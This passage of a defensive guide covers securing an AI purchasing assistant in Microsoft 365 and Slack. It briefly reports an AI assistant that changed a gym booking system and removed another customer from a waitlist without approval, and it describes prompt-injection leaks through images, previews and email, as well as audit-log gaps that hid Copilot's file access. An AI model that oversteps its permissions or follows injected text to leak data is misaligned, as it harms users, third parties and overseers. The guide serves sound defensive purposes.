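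Counting the paths helps an organisation find gaps but does not measure its risk, because the nine paths are not equally dangerous. Anyone can send an email, but only a supplier, or someone posing as one, can put a note on an invoice.

### What should the assistant be allowed to do?

Before it changes any security setting, the manufacturer can reduce the possible damage by giving the assistant less to do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with help from cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, includes the example of a purchasing agent. In the example, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and changes contracts and approves payments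 with the agent's permissions. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took all of these actions.

The agencies recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out much of a purchasing assistant's work, since supplier prices are sensitive. However, the same guidance explains how people should approve high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks. They advise those organisations to start with little access and extend it in stages.

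The manufacturer could reasonably start with an assistant that looks things up and drafts orders, while a buyer places each order in the business software. This saves the buyers less time than an assistant that places orders itself. Some of the work may not need an assistant. For instance, an ordinary report can list unpaid invoices each week, and the agencies also suggest considering such simpler solutions.

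### The settings and what they cost

The defaults below come from the software makers' documents. Those marked "2024" are from an April 2024 version of Microsoft's *Teams settings and policies reference*, so an administrator should check that they are still current.

| Setting | Default | What users lose if the company tightens it |
|---|---|---|
| Guest access in Teams | On | Suppliers and consultants can no longer work in the company's channels |
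| Email to Teams channels | On, with no limit on the sender's domain (2024) | Mail from outside no longer appears in the channel |
| App permissions in Teams | Staff cannot upload their own apps (2024) | Staff have to ask before using a new app |
| Link previews in Teams | On (2024) | The title and picture under every link, including colleagues' links |
| Link previews in Slack | On for most links | Details of linked tickets and files |
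| Restricted access to a SharePoint site | Off | People outside a chosen group can no longer open the site |
| Restricted content discovery in SharePoint | Off | Staff can no longer find the site's files through Copilot or a company-wide search |
| Encryption through a sensitivity label | Depends on the company's labels | People with limited rights cannot use AI on the file |
| Download blocking in SharePoint | Off | Downloading, printing, syncing and moving files, and opening them in Word or Excel |
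| Link between SAP's Joule and Microsoft 365 Copilot | Off | Staff have to switch between the two assistants |

### Who can write to the assistant

Microsoft turns on both guest access and external access in Teams by default. External access lets people chat from their own tenants. The manufacturer could turn guest access off, but its engineers may work with suppliers in Teams every day. A less disruptive solution is to keep guests in separate channels that the assistant doesn't read.

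Outsiders' text could still reach a channel after the guests were removed. A Teams channel can have its own email address, and mail sent there appears among the channel's messages. With the defaults in the table, a stranger who learned the address could apparently post to the purchasing channel without an account. An administrator can limit senders to the company's own domain.

App permissions determine which other assistants and bots staff can add to Teams. An administrator can allow all apps, allow or block specific ones, or block them all. For a team that handles contracts, allowing only specific apps seems worth the extra requests to the IT department, because each bot adds new ways for data to enter and leave.

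Teams also warns users about malicious links and blocks dangerous file types. According to its *Teams admin center* notice, Microsoft made these protections the default from January 2026, except where administrators had already saved their own settings. They help against phishing but would probably not catch an injection, which can consist entirely of ordinary sentences.

All three inputs remain after these changes because the company needs them. Fewer people can write to the channel, but there are still nine paths.

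### From nine paths to three

Link previews are the easier leak route to block. According to Microsoft's *Manage messaging policies in Teams*, an administrator can turn them off for everyone or for selected users. Each user can have only one messaging policy at a time, so turning previews off for purchasing staff would remove them from all their chats, including those without an assistant.

If the manufacturer used Slack, each user could turn previews off, but that would leave the decision to every employee. Owners and administrators can also restrict previews of links to connected apps, according to Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences*. Turning previews off in the assistant's own messages inconveniences users least, but its developer has to do that.

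Images from outside servers are harder to block. Microsoft's list of messaging settings has switches for animated pictures from Giphy, memes and stickers, but none for these images. The manufacturer therefore depends on the assistant's maker to block them. Salesforce lets administrators edit the list of web addresses that Agentforce may show, whereas Microsoft itself maintains the list for Copilot's answers. A company that builds its own bot can have it reply in plain text, but users then lose useful pictures, such as a supplier's photo of a spare part.

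The block also has to cover the messages the assistant sends, since Copilot Cowork leaked data through images in messages to its own user.

The company can harmlessly test whether images and links let data out. In a test tenant, it can have the assistant show an image and a link that both point to a web server the company owns but has not put on any list of allowed addresses. If the server's log then contains a request that nobody made by clicking, data can leave by that route without a click.

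With images and previews blocked, three paths remain, one from each input, and all of them lead through email.

### Approval for outside recipients

The manufacturer cannot close this last exit without giving up a main function of the assistant, but it can require a buyer to approve every email with a recipient outside the company. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance says that the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Here, ordinary program code can compare the recipients' addresses with the company's domains, so instructions in a supplier's email cannot create an exception.

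Cowork also prompts for approval before emailing other people, but it offers a "Don't ask again" option. PromptArmor advises companies to prohibit this option for sending email, posting in Teams and changing files, but it names no setting that would enforce the ban, so companies may have to rely on staff to follow it.

Approval takes more work in purchasing than in most departments, because much of the email goes to suppliers. A buyer who sends suppliers thirty emails a day has thirty drafts to approve, and may well stop reading them by the afternoon. The company could exempt a fixed delivery reminder in which program code fills in only the order number, since the model can't add anything to it. Buyers would then have more attention for the emails the model has written.

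The three paths have safeguards, but attackers can still use them. Even an attentive buyer can miss data that an attacker has disguised, as in the reply that disclosed a revenue figure disguised as a meeting date.

### Less to steal

An attack may still succeed, so it matters how much the assistant can read. SharePoint has two settings that are easy to confuse. Restricted access control limits a site to chosen groups, which affects both people and the assistant. Restricted content discovery leaves everyone's permissions in place but keeps the site out of Copilot and company-wide search. The manufacturer could use the first for board papers that no buyer should open, and the second for old tenders that buyers occasionally need but the assistant doesn't.

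Permissions also go out of date. PromptArmor's guide recommends regular reviews and explains how an administrator can ask the owners of up to 100 sites at a time to check who has access.

Sensitivity labels work on individual files. If a label encrypts a file, Copilot and other supported AI apps can return its contents only if the user has the right to view the file and the right to extract content from it. The manufacturer can therefore let buyers read a comparison of suppliers' prices but keep it from the assistant, by giving them only the right to view it, though they will not be able to copy text from it either. When Cowork bases a new Word document on labelled files, the document inherits the highest-priority label among them, but users can always replace that label with another, and can remove it unless the company makes labels mandatory.

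Labels protect only the files that have them, so PromptArmor recommends rules that apply them automatically. Labels also depend on Microsoft's software working correctly. In January 2026 it did not, and Copilot summarised labelled mail that it should have ignored.

Download blocking, which would have kept Cowork from leaking download links, is the crudest of these controls. Microsoft lets administrators apply it to single sites or through a label, but not to the whole organisation at once. They can exempt site owners or chosen groups. Losing Excel would be too disruptive for most of a purchasing department's spreadsheets, but it may be acceptable for a site with signed contracts, which people mainly read.

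Programs that run under their own identity, such as virus scanners, are exempt from download blocking. If the purchasing assistant uses a service account, the company should check whether the exemption covers the assistant.

### False answers, wrong orders and leaks to colleagues

Closing all nine paths would still not prevent a false answer, such as the supplier's invented 6% price increase. The agencies advise checking critical facts against several sources. In this case, the business software could retrieve the signed contract price from the record without passing it through the model, and show it to the buyer next to the draft order.

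An assistant can also place wrong orders without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. Similarly, a purchasing assistant that has to get bearings by Friday might cancel another department's order to free up stock. If it can only draft orders, a buyer has a chance to notice the mistake.

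The assistant can also send colleagues data that is not meant for them, because the manufacturer's rule does not require approval for internal email. An injected instruction or a mistake could send a supplier's bank details to the whole sales team. Requiring approval for internal email would cause roughly the same problem as the thirty drafts. Limiting which files the assistant can open is a better remedy, because it also limits what the assistant can send. Cowork also displays the highest-priority label among the sources of its latest answer, which may stop a buyer from forwarding the answer without thinking.

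### What the logs record

Suppose a supplier knows a rival's prices, and the manufacturer wants to find out whether its assistant leaked them. Microsoft automatically records interactions with Copilot and with agents built with Copilot Studio if the organisation has auditing switched on. Each record identifies the user, the time and the application, and lists the files, emails and other items the assistant used. It can also include each item's sensitivity label, whether the assistant read, created or changed the item, and whether a policy blocked access to it.

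Another field marks items in which Microsoft detected an injection, but it presumably would not mark emails like those in EchoLeak and ReLeak, which Microsoft's classifier missed.

The text of the questions and answers is in the employee's mailbox, where an investigator can find it with eDiscovery, Microsoft's search tool for legal cases. To trace what the assistant did, the investigator also needs the mail system's record of sent emails and the business software's record of changes to orders, which it may list under the buyer's name. The agencies recommend logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and denying agents write access to the logs. They admit that such logs become very large and repetitive, which makes important entries hard to find.

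Microsoft charges extra for many of the records it keeps on assistants from other makers, and collects those records only after an administrator has turned the feature on. It keeps them for 180 days, so an auditor who finds a false price a year later could no longer look them up.

Detailed records have a legal drawback too. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports a law firm's warning that if the records show Copilot opening a file, the other side in a lawsuit may demand to see that file.

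### When Copilot read files without a trace

In 2025 the audit log itself turned out to be unreliable. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how Zack Korman, who was testing a product for the security firm, noticed on 4 July that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log recording it. This happened when the answer contained no link to the file, and a user could ask Copilot to leave the link out. An employee about to join a competitor could therefore have had Copilot summarise confidential documents without leaving a record. It could also happen by accident, which is how Korman found it.

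Korman reported the flaw the same day. Microsoft rated it "important" and finished fixing it on 17 August. It assigned no CVE number, saying that customers did not need to do anything, and told Korman that it had no plans to inform them. Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier.

Office 365 for IT Pros tested the repair within days. Copilot summarised a document without citing it, and this time the audit record listed the files it had consulted. But the repair could not restore the entries already missing, so a company investigating events before 18 August 2025 cannot take a missing entry as evidence that Copilot did not access a file. Korman's complaint about Microsoft's silence is therefore justified, because customers needed to know that their old logs were unreliable even though they had no patch to install.

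A second gap concerned changes to the agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that in September 2025 Copilot Studio did not record when someone removed an agent's sign-in requirement, turned off its detailed logging, shared it or published a new version. A person with editing rights could have opened an agent to the public and questioned it anonymously without leaving a record of either. Microsoft fixed the logging by early October. In November, Datadog found that changes to the sign-in requirement and detailed logging were again missing from the log, and in March 2026 they were still logged only some of the time. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells log monitoring, but any Copilot Studio customer can repeat its test.

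The manufacturer could test its logging in a day. An employee asks the assistant about a test file, and an administrator changes the sign-in setting of a test agent. Both then check whether their actions appear in the logs after 24 hours, which is how long Datadog waited for late records.

The company should repeat such checks, because software makers change the settings as well as the logs. According to PromptArmor, Microsoft removed the setting that administrators had used to control access to the Chinese model DeepSeek on 25 June 2026. Skills in Cowork could still call the model, and switching Cowork off seemed to be the only way left to prevent this.
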